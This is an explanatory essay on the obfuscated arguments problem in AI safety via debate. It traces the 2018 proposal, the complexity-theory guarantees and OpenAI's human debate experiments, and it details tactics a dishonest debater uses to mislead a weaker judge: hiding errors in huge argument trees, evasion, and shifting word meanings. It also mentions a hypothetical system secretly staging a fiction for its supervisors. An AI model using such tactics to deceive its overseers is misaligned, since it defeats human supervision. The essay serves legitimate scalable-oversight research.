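# The obfuscated arguments problem in AI debate, from theoretical worry to human experiments

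## Debate as a way to supervise AI, and the assumption behind its guarantee

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers their human supervisors cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a judge who knows less than either of them, and the judge's verdict decides which one earns the training reward. The method has a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater defending a wrong answer builds an argument so large that its opponent is sure the conclusion is wrong but cannot find the step that fails. Researchers at OpenAI named the problem in 2020, after people playing the AI debaters had run into it, but critics had already described it on paper. This history makes debate a useful case for asking how much weight AI safety researchers should give a failure described on paper before anyone has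 seen it happen.

### The supervision problem

In much of current AI training, people compare or score a system's outputs, and the training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This rewards whatever looks good to the rater, so it rewards good work reliably only if the rater can tell good from bad. *Writeup*, a 2020 account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of their research at OpenAI, compares this to hiring a physicist to answer physics questions and paying according to how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist has little reason to be careful, or even correct. *Writeup* also cites a system that learned the wrong behaviour in a three-dimensional simulator because that behaviour looked right in the two-dimensional clip the human rater saw.

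AI work becomes harder to judge as it grows in scope. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project. Such a project has unwritten requirements, for instance that the researcher should not compute statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then report the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished project directly. Scalable oversight is the general task of getting accurate supervision from people with limited time and knowledge as AI systems' work outgrows what they can check.

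### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, started from a ladder of tasks. At the bottom, a person can simply show the system what to do. Higher up, the person cannot perform the task but recognises success, as with a simulated robot doing a backflip. Higher still, the person cannot recognise success either, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw. But the alleged flaw might itself be a mistake, and exposing that might take a further objection, and so on. Their proposal was to let the two systems carry on until they reach something a person can judge:

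1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each trains to win as often as possible.

Both debaters can be copies of one model that trains against itself, as the strongest Go programs do. Developers don't instruct either copy to lie, and the two may even give the same answer. The hope is that training produces two debaters who both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. In experiments, however, researchers usually assign an honest debater to defend the correct answer and a dishonest one to defend a worse answer, to test whether the honest debater wins. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the opening answer alone.

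Debate's guarantee rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They left it to experiments to determine whether this is true in any particular setting.

"AI safety via debate" first illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses, because she has given up on Alaska. The debaters never list everything that bears on the choice. The complete case for an answer is a huge branching tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge sees only one path through it, chosen by two opponents each looking for the other's weakest point.

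### A debate about prime numbers

Later versions of debate made the narrowing explicit. Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, a debater backs a claim with a few subclaims, the opponent raises objections, and the next round covers only one disputed objection. Splitting a claim into subclaims is called decomposition. Doing it repeatedly produces an argument tree, whose end points, the leaves, are small enough for the judge to check. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

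Their worked example asks how many prime numbers there are up to 20. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, and the right answer is eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. Alice, the dishonest debater, claims there are nine, and Bob, the honest debater, objects that there are eight.

Alice has to support her total with counts for smaller ranges that add up to nine. There are actually four primes up to 10 and four more up to 20, so at least one of her counts must be false. She claims five for the lower half and, correctly, four for the upper half. Bob objects to her count of five.

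The second round concerns only the numbers up to 10. There are three primes up to 5, so Alice needs two "between 5 and 10" to reach her total of five. She can exploit the ambiguity of that phrase, which may or may not include 5. If it does, the range contains 5 and 7 and the subclaim is true, but she has counted 5 twice, so her subclaims no longer support the total. If it doesn't, the range contains only 7 and the subclaim is false. Before choosing his objection, Bob uses a rule called cross-examination to make her say which she means. She says she means numbers above 5 and up to 10, so he objects to her count for that range.

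That leaves a disagreement about the range from 6 to 10, where Bob claims one prime and his opponent claims two. The judge checks those five numbers, finds that only 7 is prime, and Bob wins the whole debate without the judge having to count the primes up to 20.

If a total is false, some count beneath it must be false or some split must be faulty. The rules don't guarantee that Bob can tell where the error is, but with numbers this small he can find it by counting.

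The same narrowing is supposed to work outside mathematics. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes one AI that writes a large software change and another that reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces through the function, the reviewer disputes one library call, the first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can check which version is running without having read the rest of the code.

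### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues also made a mathematical argument for debate, based on computational complexity theory, the study of how the time and memory needed to answer a question grow with the question's length. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that length, such as the square or the cube. Theorists roughly equate polynomial time with feasibility. When the number of steps grows exponentially, each added symbol may double the work, which soon becomes too much for any computer.

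Three classes of yes-or-no question matter here.

- **P** contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time.
- **NP** contains those where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof is hard. "Does this number have a divisor between 1 and a million?" is of this kind, because anyone who receives the divisor can do the division.
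- **PSPACE** contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Whether there are exactly *k* primes among the numbers of up to *n* binary digits belongs here: a computer can go through all 2ⁿ numbers one at a time and needs to remember only its place and the running count.

Every question in P is also in NP, and every question in NP is also in PSPACE. Most theorists believe each class is strictly larger than the one before, though nobody has proved it.

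The human judge can be modeled as a polynomial-time algorithm *H*. Working alone on a question *q*, *H* can settle the questions in P. If an AI system can give *H* a proof *x*, the answer is yes when *H* accepts some *x*, written ∃x H(q, x), and *H* can settle the questions in NP. If an opponent can then reply with *y*, the answer is yes when the first system has some *x* that *H* accepts whatever the reply, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀.

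By a textbook theorem, any question in PSPACE can take this form, with a number of turns that grows only polynomially with the question's length. If the true answer is yes, Alice can win whatever Bob does, and if it is no, Bob can win whatever Alice does. So when both play optimally, *H* reaches the right verdict by examining only the sequence of moves they made, even though a debate with 100 turns and two options at each has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences.

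A judge who could check only NP proofs unaided can decide any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate between two perfect debaters. This guarantee made debate attractive because it suggested that human supervision need not limit what a trained system could safely do.

### The debater who always finds the lie

The proof assumes optimal play at every turn. Suppose the true answer is no and Alice has just made her move. There must be a reply *y* that defeats her, but to find it Bob has to work out how the rest of the game would go, a problem nearly as large as the original one. In terms of subclaims, Bob must know in every round which of Alice's subclaims is false, not just that her conclusion is false.

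In the prime-counting debate, Bob may need far more computation than the judge. Irving and colleagues describe a version for all numbers of up to *n* binary digits, in which Alice repeatedly halves the range and Bob says which half she has miscounted. For *n* = 200, the debate lasts about 200 rounds, and the judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test whether a single number is prime. Bob needs roughly 2 to the power *n*/2 steps to count exactly with the best method that Irving and colleagues cite, which here is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If he cannot do the count, he has to guess, and a wrong guess may send the debate into a half where Alice's number is correct, in which case he loses. If Alice always gives a correct number for one half, his chance of guessing right ten times in a row is about one in a thousand.

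But Alice would need the same enormous computation to keep one half true each time, so prime counting doesn't show that debate fails when both debaters have limited computing power. To show that, critics would need an argument that takes little computation to build and a lot to refute, and they tried to describe one in their formal cases.

Irving and colleagues stated the assumption openly. They wrote that they allowed the models "arbitrary computational power", called the complexity results only analogies, and did not expect practical systems to handle all of PSPACE. They acknowledged that no practical system can play optimally, that what matters is play near the optimum, and that their hope that near-optimal play would be honest was far from a solid argument. They also said that the debaters must be roughly matched in strength, since a much stronger debater might tell lies that the other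 cannot refute. Training two copies of one model matches their strength but does not ensure that either copy can find every flaw.

In *Debate update*, the 2020 post that set out the obfuscated arguments problem, Barnes and Christiano explained that they had hoped debaters could rely on clever internal representations rather than unlimited computing power. They thought such representations might let a trained model solve problems that would be exponentially large if spelled out in human terms, and that in a debate the model could unpack just the disputed part for the judge. The theorem doesn't directly support this hope, because its debaters find the false subclaim by unlimited search and don't need clever representations. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later identified the computing requirement as a limit of the original framework,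 in which the honest side must be able to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps.

### Completeness, soundness and two standards of proof

Later work on debate states its guarantees as two properties, completeness (a correct claim can be defended successfully) and soundness (an incorrect claim can be defeated). Brown-Cohen and colleagues define these precisely for a debate in which *A* argues for "yes" and *B* for "no", using two probabilities, *c* above one half and *s* below it. The protocol (the rules of the debate) is complete if, whenever the true answer is yes, an honest *A* gets the judge to accept with probability at least *c*, whatever *B* does. It is sound if, whenever the true answer is no, an honest *B* keeps the probability of acceptance at or below *s*, whatever *A* does. Where no chance is involved, *c* is 1 and *s* is 0, so the honest side always wins.

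Their definition also limits how long the honest debaters may run. The 2018 protocol has both properties if their running time is unlimited. With bounded computation, which is all any real debater has, the protocol may not be sound, because a false claim will stand if *B* cannot find the flaw.

Soundness proofs can give guarantees of different strength. Li and colleagues distinguish protocols that are sound on every question from protocols that are sound on average over some distribution of questions. An average guarantee still allows wrong verdicts on a small fraction of questions.

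Researchers face a similar choice when they decide whether to pursue a method at all. Under a worst-case standard, they reject a method if anyone can describe a plausible case in which it fails. In his essay *My research methodology*, Christiano applied this standard to training on human feedback. He imagined a system whose planning leads it to secretly gather resources and use them to stage a fiction that looks better to its supervisors than any real outcome. He thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually, though far from certain. But he saw no contradiction between the story and what he knew about the world. That was enough for him to conclude that human feedback cannot handle the worst plausible situation and to look for another algorithm.

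Under a typical-case standard, researchers judge a method by how well it works on the cases they expect in practice. Irving and colleagues leaned toward this standard when they called the success of debate an empirical question about practical systems and actual human judges.

A counterexample is a described case in which a method fails to do what its proponents claim. For a researcher who works to the worst case, one counterexample is enough to show that the method needs repair or a narrower claim. It can be contrived, as long as it stays coherent when someone fills in the details. A researcher who works to the typical case will first ask how often anything like it comes up, and may reasonably carry on until debaters start losing that way on ordinary questions. Debate complicates this second approach because the dishonest debater chooses the argument, so a kind of argument that would almost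 never arise by chance can become common once it wins.

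## The worry on paper, 2018 to early 2020

Most of the early written doubts about limited debaters came from the people who had proposed debate. Irving and colleagues knew in 2018 that no practical system would play optimally, and they commented on the consequences throughout their paper. Several of these comments describe part of the obfuscated arguments problem, though none describes it in full.

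### Doubts in the 2018 paper

Irving and colleagues saw that a system might need more capacity to defend an answer in a debate than to know it. They thought systems trained by debate might therefore be weaker than systems trained in other ways, which would make developers less likely to use the method. They did not mention that a dishonest debater could exploit this gap to win with wrong answers.

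Irving and colleagues came closer to the obfuscated arguments problem when they imagined a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. One debater says the proof first goes wrong at a particular lemma on page 1729. The other defends the lemma, and they narrow the dispute to a single inference that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues asked whether a debater could "sneak in a statement that appears logical but contains a hidden flaw" without the opponent pointing it out. Their main concern here was the judge, who has to check inferences full of words she doesn't understand. In their example, the debater attacking the proof already knows where the first mistake is, whereas an obfuscated argument works only when the opposing debater doesn't know where the flaw is.

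Irving and colleagues also suggested giving each debater access to the other's internal computations, which they expected to make "intentional lies trivial to discover if not to refute". The obfuscated arguments problem depends on this difference between discovering a lie and refuting it. But if Alice has built an argument without knowing which of her statements is false, Bob won't find the flaw by reading her thoughts.

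Irving and colleagues' clearest example of a guarantee that real debaters could not use involves simulations. Two debaters can check a very long simulation by repeatedly halving it, as in the prime-counting debate, until they reach one step they disagree about. But if the steps involve chance, a dishonest Alice can choose random outcomes that are plausible at every step but wildly improbable together, such as a thousand heads in a row. In theory, fixing all the random outcomes in advance, as part of the question, prevents this because each step then has only one correct result. They thought that practical systems probably could not learn to play this version of the game, especially where small differences early in the simulation grow into large ones later. They left finding a better protocol as an open problem.

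They also proposed a safeguard for questions that are too hard: letting debaters admit ignorance. The judge would reward a debater who says that nobody can settle the question, provided she can defend that claim against her opponent. Suppose the debaters disagree about who would win a long board game and have only 100 moves to show it. Alice says the game will go on too long to settle. They then play, with Bob trying to win within 100 moves and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins in time, he has refuted her.

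Debate works when the difficulty is the length of the game and the debaters play well. Irving and colleagues described a failure that developers might never notice, in which one debater, Alice, should admit ignorance but her opponent, Bob, cannot win by pointing that out. An obfuscated argument can produce this failure by letting Alice claim more than she can know without Bob being able to show what is wrong with her claim.

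At the end of the paper they asked for theoretical models with more realistic debaters and judges.

### Two papers from 2019

The next public statement on weak debaters was a short one in Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). The paper proposed testing debate with people in all the roles, because the AI systems of the time could not hold a debate in ordinary language. Irving and Askell wrote that if debaters are bad at predicting which debates will win, they will miss important arguments and the answers will get worse. They hoped misleading behaviour would still lose as long as the two sides were reasonably well matched. They then set debaters' ability aside and spent the rest of the paper mostly on judges.

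Obfuscated arguments directly challenge that hope because they work between equally matched debaters. Irving and Askell returned to weak debaters as a difficulty for experimenters. A human expert may be a poor liar, from lack of practice or inclination, so an honest win in an experiment may prove little. They worried that the dishonest side might be too weak to test the method properly, but did not discuss an honest side too weak to find the error.

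*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) supplied some of the missing theory. In its simplest model, the world is a list of features, and the question concerns some of them. On each turn, a debater truthfully reveals one feature. The judge draws the correct conclusions from what she sees, but the debate lasts only a fixed number of turns.

They found that such debates go wrong on several kinds of question. Suppose the question is whether ten switches are all on. They are, and Bob says so, but he has only five turns, enough to show the judge five switches. A judge who considers each switch equally likely to be on or off will then put the chance that all ten are on at only 1 in 32. Alice, who says they are not all on, wins by talking about something else. On other questions, Alice can keep pointing to apparent problems that each take Bob a turn or more to explain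 away, until the judge loses patience and goes with her first impression.

These failures resemble obfuscated arguments in that a large structure hides the truth from the judge, but they differ in what the debaters know. Suppose one of the ten switches is off and Alice claims that all ten are on. Her claim is conjunctive, meaning that it fails if any part fails. In the model, Bob can see every switch, so he reveals the one that is off and wins on his first turn. In an obfuscated argument, he would know that some switch was off but not which one. Kovařík and Carey mentioned debaters with partial information as a possible extension, chiefly for questions about human preferences, but their results assume debaters who see the whole world and play optimally.

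Kovařík and Carey left weaker debaters to future work, but made some good guesses about them. They expected new kinds of fallacious argument to appear. They also thought a losing debater might complicate the debate on purpose, as losing Go players do, because a more chaotic game gives the weaker position a better chance. Irving and colleagues had made a similar comparison with Go in 2018. People later used deliberate complication as part of their strategy in real debates. To study weak debaters, Kovařík and Carey suggested giving two copies of one algorithm different amounts of computing power. That would show what happens when one debater is much stronger than the other, but the obfuscated arguments problem can arise without such an advantage.

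### Who raised it first

Barnes and Christiano published the post that named the problem in December 2020. They credited "Geoffrey and others" with raising the general problem several years earlier, and described it as cases where optimal play takes more computation than the debaters have. "Geoffrey" is presumably Geoffrey Irving, whom they thank by full name elsewhere in the post. They linked to an online document as evidence, but a reader commented that it appeared to be private.

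The weaker form of this claim is easy to believe, since Irving wrote, as lead author of a 2018 paper, that optimal play is out of reach. Outsiders can't tell how much further the private discussion went, who the others were, when they wrote, or whether they described a strategy in which a dishonest debater designs an argument to hide its flaw. Describing that strategy would have been a much more specific prediction than warning that optimal play is out of reach, which applies to almost any game. Anyone citing this case as a success for theory would need to know which of the two the document contains.

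A more explicit early statement may exist outside the published papers, perhaps in an interview such as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). Among the papers discussed here, the first full description of the problem is in the writeup that Barnes and colleagues published in February 2020.

### The long computation problem

Barnes and colleagues called it the long computation problem. Under their rules, the judge assumes that a debater's argument is correct if the other debater cannot show a flaw in it. They thought a dishonest debater could therefore force at least a draw by making a very large argument whose flaw her opponent could not find. They thanked Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, for ideas about the problem but did not say which ideas were his.

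The writeup, which covers research from the second half of 2019, was partly a forecast and partly a response to a problem that had already occurred. It mentions a practice debate about water pressure in which Barnes, arguing both sides, ran into the problem. Its two formal cases were attempts to state exactly what had gone wrong.

### A string nobody can find

In one case, the question is whether any string of binary digits has a certain property, which the judge can test for any single string. Bob, the honest debater, has a sound argument that such a string must exist, but the argument doesn't tell him what it is. Arguments of this kind are common in mathematics. For example, if a town has more residents than there are hairs on any resident's head, two residents must have the same number of hairs, but the argument doesn't identify them.

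Alice says that no such string exists, and supports her claim by splitting the possibilities:

1. No string that begins with 0 has the property.
2. No string that begins with 1 has the property.

If both statements are true, her conclusion follows, so one of them must be false. Bob has no idea which. He can object to both, but the next round will cover only one objection. If they dispute the strings that begin with 0, Alice splits those into strings that begin with 00 and strings that begin with 01, and Bob faces the same choice again.

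Suppose the strings are 20 binary digits long and exactly one has the property. Alice's argument tree then has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, leaves, one for each string. Each split halves Bob's chance of still being in the part of the tree that contains the string with the property, so his chance of reaching it after twenty splits is 1 in 1,048,576. If he misses it, the judge tests the last remaining string, finds that it lacks the property, as Alice said, and rules for her. Bob would need about 727,000 separate debates for an even chance of finding the string at least once.

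A computer could test a million strings in a moment, so in this small version Bob would find the right one beforehand. With 200 digits he couldn't, and the odds against him would be far worse. Alice's task would hardly change, because she only has to add a digit in each round. This example is stronger than the prime-counting debate, where Alice needed an enormous computation, because here she can build the argument without knowing anything about the string.

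Bob has a sound argument of his own, but Alice can keep the debate on her list of cases. This is because Barnes and colleagues had not settled how to choose which objection goes forward and, to be cautious, let Alice, the dishonest debater, choose. The judge could instead compare the two arguments as wholes and decide which seems stronger, but that would give up the narrowing that debate relies on.

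### Hiding a miscount

In the other case, Alice hides a small error in a large count. Both debaters can count short ranges exactly. For longer ranges they have a rule of thumb whose errors average to zero, though they know the exact total for a few.

Suppose two debaters are counting items in a range of 64 short blocks. Both know the total is 640, but Alice claims 644. She needs counts for the two halves that add up to 644. Her rule of thumb gives 325 and 315, which is 4 short, so she adds 2 to each and claims 327 and 317.

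Suppose Bob disputes the 327. The rule of thumb gives 160 and 165 for the two quarters inside that half, which is 2 short, so Alice adds 1 to each and claims 161 and 166. Bob then disputes the 161. The next estimates are 82 and 78, which is 1 short. Alice cannot split one item, so she adds it to either estimate and claims 83 and 78, or 82 and 79.

Suppose the estimates are correct, but neither debater can trust them to within a single item. In every earlier round, both of Alice's counts were false, so Bob could not choose wrongly. From here on, only one is false, and he has to guess which. The table shows the disputed range narrowing to a single block.

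| Splits so far | Blocks in the disputed range | Surplus, if the count is still false | Chance that the count is still false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 4 | certain |
| 1 | 32 | 2 | certain |
| 2 | 16 | 1 | certain |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 in 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 8 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 16 |

The final odds are 4 in 64 because four of the 64 blocks have a false count and Bob's guesses lead him to a random block. In general, with *s* splits and *k* false leaves, random choices reach a false leaf with probability *k*/2ˢ.

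Barnes and colleagues express this in logarithms. Each random choice puts about half of the remaining errors out of reach, so after about log₂ *k* choices, only about one of *k* errors is left. That takes two choices with four errors and about ten with a thousand. Every choice after that halves Bob's chance of winning. In a tree with 20 splits, a thousand false leaves give him a chance of only about 1 in 1,000. The missing string is the extreme case, with a single error, so his chance halves from the first split.

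The counting example is less secure than the search example. Alice's rule of thumb has to be accurate enough to get most of her counts for single blocks right, or Bob will have extra errors to catch. But Bob has the same rule of thumb, and if it is accurate enough to reveal a surplus of one, he can follow that surplus down to a single block. Barnes and colleagues ask only for a heuristic that is "fairly accurate" and do not work out how much room there is between these limits. The counting example does add a way to disguise the error. Alice begins with a total that both debaters know to be false, and after a few rounds each of her counts looks like an ordinary estimate.

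### What the two cases prove

The search case shows that debate under rules of this kind is not sound when the debaters have limited computing power. A dishonest debater can defend some false claims almost every time, even against an honest opponent who knows they are false and has the same computing power. Giving the judge more time to examine the last step would not help, because she already judges it correctly. She reaches the wrong verdict because the debate ends on a part of the argument that contains no error.

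The result holds only if the string is hard to find. If P equalled NP, a debater could find any string whose property is quick to check, and the case would fail, but few theorists expect P to equal NP. A more serious limit is that the cases cover only one debate protocol, in which the dishonest debater may split her claim however she likes and any argument that survives challenge counts as correct. They don't rule out a protocol that restricts how she may split a claim or requires more of an argument before accepting it.

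The missing string counts against the method by the worst-case standard, but it is much weaker evidence about how often debates will fail. Few practical questions are about whether a string with some property exists, and a judge might learn to distrust an argument that only lists cases and gives no reason to believe any of them. To do real damage, a dishonest debater would need to build a similar argument about something like a melting iceberg or a software change, and make it look like an honest explanation. Barnes and Christiano claimed only one observation as new, that people debating in ordinary language could frequently create such situations in a form that was hard to tell from honest play.

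## The human debate experiments of 2019 and 2020

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI began testing whether the honest side wins debates, using people in place of AI systems, as Irving and Askell had proposed. Two people who understood a physics problem debated it, and someone who knew much less physics judged them. One debater had to stay honest throughout, while the dishonest one could use any means the rules allowed.

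Barnes and colleagues thought that if they could find rules under which laypeople got honest help from rival experts, developers could train AI systems under similar rules. If they couldn't, they thought it would probably also be hard to train AI systems with superhuman expertise to help honestly.

In an April 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Elizabeth Barnes, who ran much of the project, said that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for what they had done. She described people trying to win the game by playing it strategically, while the team kept changing the rules to favour honesty. She also said that debate suits this kind of work because it follows only one path through the argument tree, so it takes two debaters and a judge. In a related method, separate people each answer one small part of a question without seeing the rest, so imitating it for a tree with 30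 parts would take 30 people.

### Questions from *Thinking Physics*

The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need careful thought but little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level will fall, stay the same or rise when the ice melts. It stays the same, if we ignore the tiny weight of the air, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and melts into that much water.

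Barnes and colleagues had also tried debates about a written text that the debaters could read in full, while the judge saw only short quotations. They preferred physics because it forced judges to deal with unfamiliar and confusing concepts, as anyone supervising a very capable AI system would have to.

The team wanted questions that debaters could reliably answer but attentive judges often got wrong, with no single decisive argument for the right answer. They looked for "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't", so that a failure would be easy to trace. Some questions turned out to be unsuitable. For one question about a slinky, videos show exactly how it behaves, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation, so they could debate only the video evidence. Other questions had a second reasonable answer, which the team noticed only while preparing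 the dishonest side's case.

The team later added a question-definer, whom debaters could ask to clarify the question's wording, to stop debates from turning into arguments about what the question meant. The question-definer knew about as much physics as the judge and saw neither the debate nor the answer.

### From crowd workers to trial and repair

The team originally planned a fairly conventional study. Debaters would take turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, would read the transcripts and choose a winner. The team would then compare the workers' accuracy with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of either the correct or the incorrect answer.

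The team gave up this plan partly because workers tried to finish as fast as possible, and it doubted that screening for smart ones would solve this. The team then recruited better judges and let them interact with the debaters, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

In theory the honest debater has a systematic advantage, because he can always direct the debate to the flaw in his opponent's argument, but in the experiments dishonest debaters often avoided exposure. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to identify the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide, because a modest improvement over a baseline would not give them confidence in the method. They also wanted everyone involved to feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage. Checking debates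 against this standard was much quicker than collecting enough judgments for a statistical comparison.

By the last quarter of 2019, the team was doing most of the debating and judging internally, in a loop:

1. Hold debates and see whether they work.
2. If they work reliably, try to break the rules with more debates, harder questions or a bounty for dishonest wins.
3. If they fail, work out exactly what went wrong.
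4. Change the rules to prevent it, and start again.

The loop could also end in a useful negative result, ideally a clear explanation of why debate cannot handle some class of questions. The team would have settled for a single question and a dishonest strategy that reliably won on it.

When the researchers recruited outside judges through Positly, another online service, they again got poor judgments. Barnes and Christiano blamed this at least partly on inattention and weak critical reasoning. They introduced a short test and accepted only people who answered all five reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics requirement kept out judges who might have solved the debate problem without the debaters' help.

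### Evasion

In the early free-text debates, the dishonest debater could avoid the weak part of her argument. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice were not equally dense throughout. The dishonest debater didn't want to answer, so she pretended not to understand what varying density meant and added a question of her own. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections the debaters had dealt with. In many debates, each side ended up repeating slightly different versions of its most compelling point.

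Barnes didn't think a more careful judge would have solved this. She asked Filan to imagine listening to two physicists discuss a problem he doesn't understand at all, each claiming the other has made a mistake. He would not know which alleged mistake to examine, but the physicists would.

The team therefore adopted the round-by-round structure of the prime-counting debate, in which the debaters' objections narrow the dispute. In each round, each side made an argument of two to four claims, totaling at most 250 characters. A debater could concede an objection or challenge it. The judge assumed that at least one debater was completely honest, so she could accept anything both sides agreed on and rule against a debater she caught in a lie.

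The new rules also made both debaters write at the same time. In the free-text debates, a dishonest debater could take control of the framework for discussing the question. An honest debater who focused on attacking that framework seemed to do worse than one who made a positive case. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, worried about a similar imbalance between attack and defence, familiar from competitive student debating. Under the new rules, both sides had to make a case and could attack the other's.

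### True claims with a misleading implication

Once each round was about a single claim, a dishonest debater could try to mislead the judge without making any false claims. Suppose an iceberg with a large air bubble is floating in a tub that is full to the brim. The air escapes, water fills the hollow, and the debaters disagree about whether the tub overflows. Alice, the dishonest debater, argues that it does:

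1. When the air escapes, the ice sinks lower.
2. More of the ice is then under water.
3. So the water spills over.

Both of her supporting claims are true. But if the ice weighs 900 grams, it has to push aside 900 millilitres of water to float, with or without the bubble. Suppose 600 millilitres of ice and the whole 300-millilitre bubble start below the waterline. After the air escapes, 900 millilitres of ice are below it. The total is still 900 millilitres, so the tub doesn't overflow. Bob, the honest debater, knows this, but if he has to dispute one of Alice's two supporting claims, he will lose.

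To fix this, Barnes and Christiano added a question to every argument: given the questions and answers in this round, which overall answer is better? Bob could now accept both claims and use the next round to debate whether they supported Alice's conclusion. Barnes and Christiano called this a meta-debate.

They also stopped asking judges whether claims were true, because the answer can be unclear even when the facts are not. For example, France has no king, so "The king of France is bald" could be called either false or neither true nor false. Judges instead chose the better of two answers to a question, which allowed an honest debater to give an uncertain answer and still beat an overconfident opponent. The drawback, Barnes told Filan, was that a debater could argue that an answer was "better" because choosing it would have good consequences. Some American student debaters similarly argue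 that the judges have an ethical obligation to vote for their team.

### Shifting meanings

Alice can also make her argument harder to attack by using vaguer words. In a real debate that Barnes and colleagues describe, the dishonest debater argued that the iceberg settles deeper once the air has escaped, which increases its displacement and makes the tub overflow. Displacement here is the volume of water that an object pushes aside. The argument depends on two claims: that the iceberg's displacement increases, and that this makes the water spill over. Whether each claim is true depends on what "the iceberg" means. With the volumes from the example above:

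| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Displacement before | Displacement after | Does it increase? | Would an increase make the water spill over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the ice | 600 ml | 900 ml | Yes | Not by itself |
| The ice and any air inside it | 900 ml | 900 ml | No | Yes |

No single meaning makes both claims true. But if Bob disputes the increase, Alice can say she meant only the ice. If he disputes the spill, she can say she meant the ice and the air. The judge concentrates on one small part of the argument and may not notice that Alice would have used the other meaning elsewhere.

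Bob could try to explain the trick, but he had only 250 characters, and the judge was already struggling with the concepts. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations did not work reliably. They also could not make every ambiguous statement an automatic loss, because honest debaters inevitably make them too. They expected the problem to become much worse with subjects less familiar than volume and displacement.

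Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but this was impractical because the debate could go in too many directions. Christiano discussed the problem with Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested questioning a version of the debater from earlier in the debate that doesn't know what has happened since, an idea that became cross-examination.

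With AI debaters, developers can save a copy of Alice immediately after she writes her argument. Bob can later ask this copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which claim Bob is planning to dispute, so it cannot choose the more convenient meaning. Bob may put the question to fresh copies about ten times and show the judge whichever answer he likes. Alice has several options, all of them bad:

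- If her copies consistently say "only the ice", Bob disputes the claim that the water spills over.
- If they consistently say "the ice and the air", he disputes the claim that the displacement increases.
- If they give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction.
- If they refuse to answer, he rephrases the question and, if necessary, quotes the refusals as evidence that she is being evasive.

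Barnes and colleagues were least sure about the last case. They said cross-examination seemed to help in practice and looked promising in several examples, but they suspected some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also increased the range of questions that debate can settle in theory, from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in exponential time, so the proof may be exponentially long.

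In an ordinary debate, if a proof is far too long for the judge to read, Alice can change her description of it depending on which part Bob disputes. If Bob can question copies of Alice that don't know which part is in dispute, she has to stick to one version of the whole proof, and he can lead the judge to an error small enough to check.

In theory this was a large gain. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a July 2020 post comparing proposals for training safe AI, placed four alternatives to debate in EXP, the class of questions an algorithm can answer in exponential time. NEXP includes every question in EXP. But a reader of the team's writeup found the linked proof hard to parse and asked for the theorem to be stated in standard terms. Like the result by Irving and colleagues, this one also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Cross-examination can expose a debater who changes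 her story, but it won't reveal the error to Bob if Alice keeps to her story and neither of them can find it.

Cross-examination may also be difficult to combine with newer forms of debate. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists this as an open problem for prover-estimator debate, a protocol that doesn't include the original method's counterarguments.

### Replacing copies with people

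The team could not save a copy of a human debater, so it had to imitate one. Its simplest method was backtracking. The debaters told each other in advance, as fully as they could, what they meant by their words. If Alice's later answer about a term surprised Bob, they returned to the round in which she had first used it. She committed to one meaning, and they replayed the debate from there, with Bob free to make different moves. This required good faith, since a debater who expected to lose could backtrack forever.

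Another method used teams of two. Alice's teammate would leave the room while she debated. If Bob suspected that Alice had changed her meaning, her teammate would come back, read the debate only up to the disputed statement, and answer Bob's question as well. Bob's teammate would then see both answers and guess which one came from Alice's teammate. If the guess was right, Bob's team would win the whole debate.

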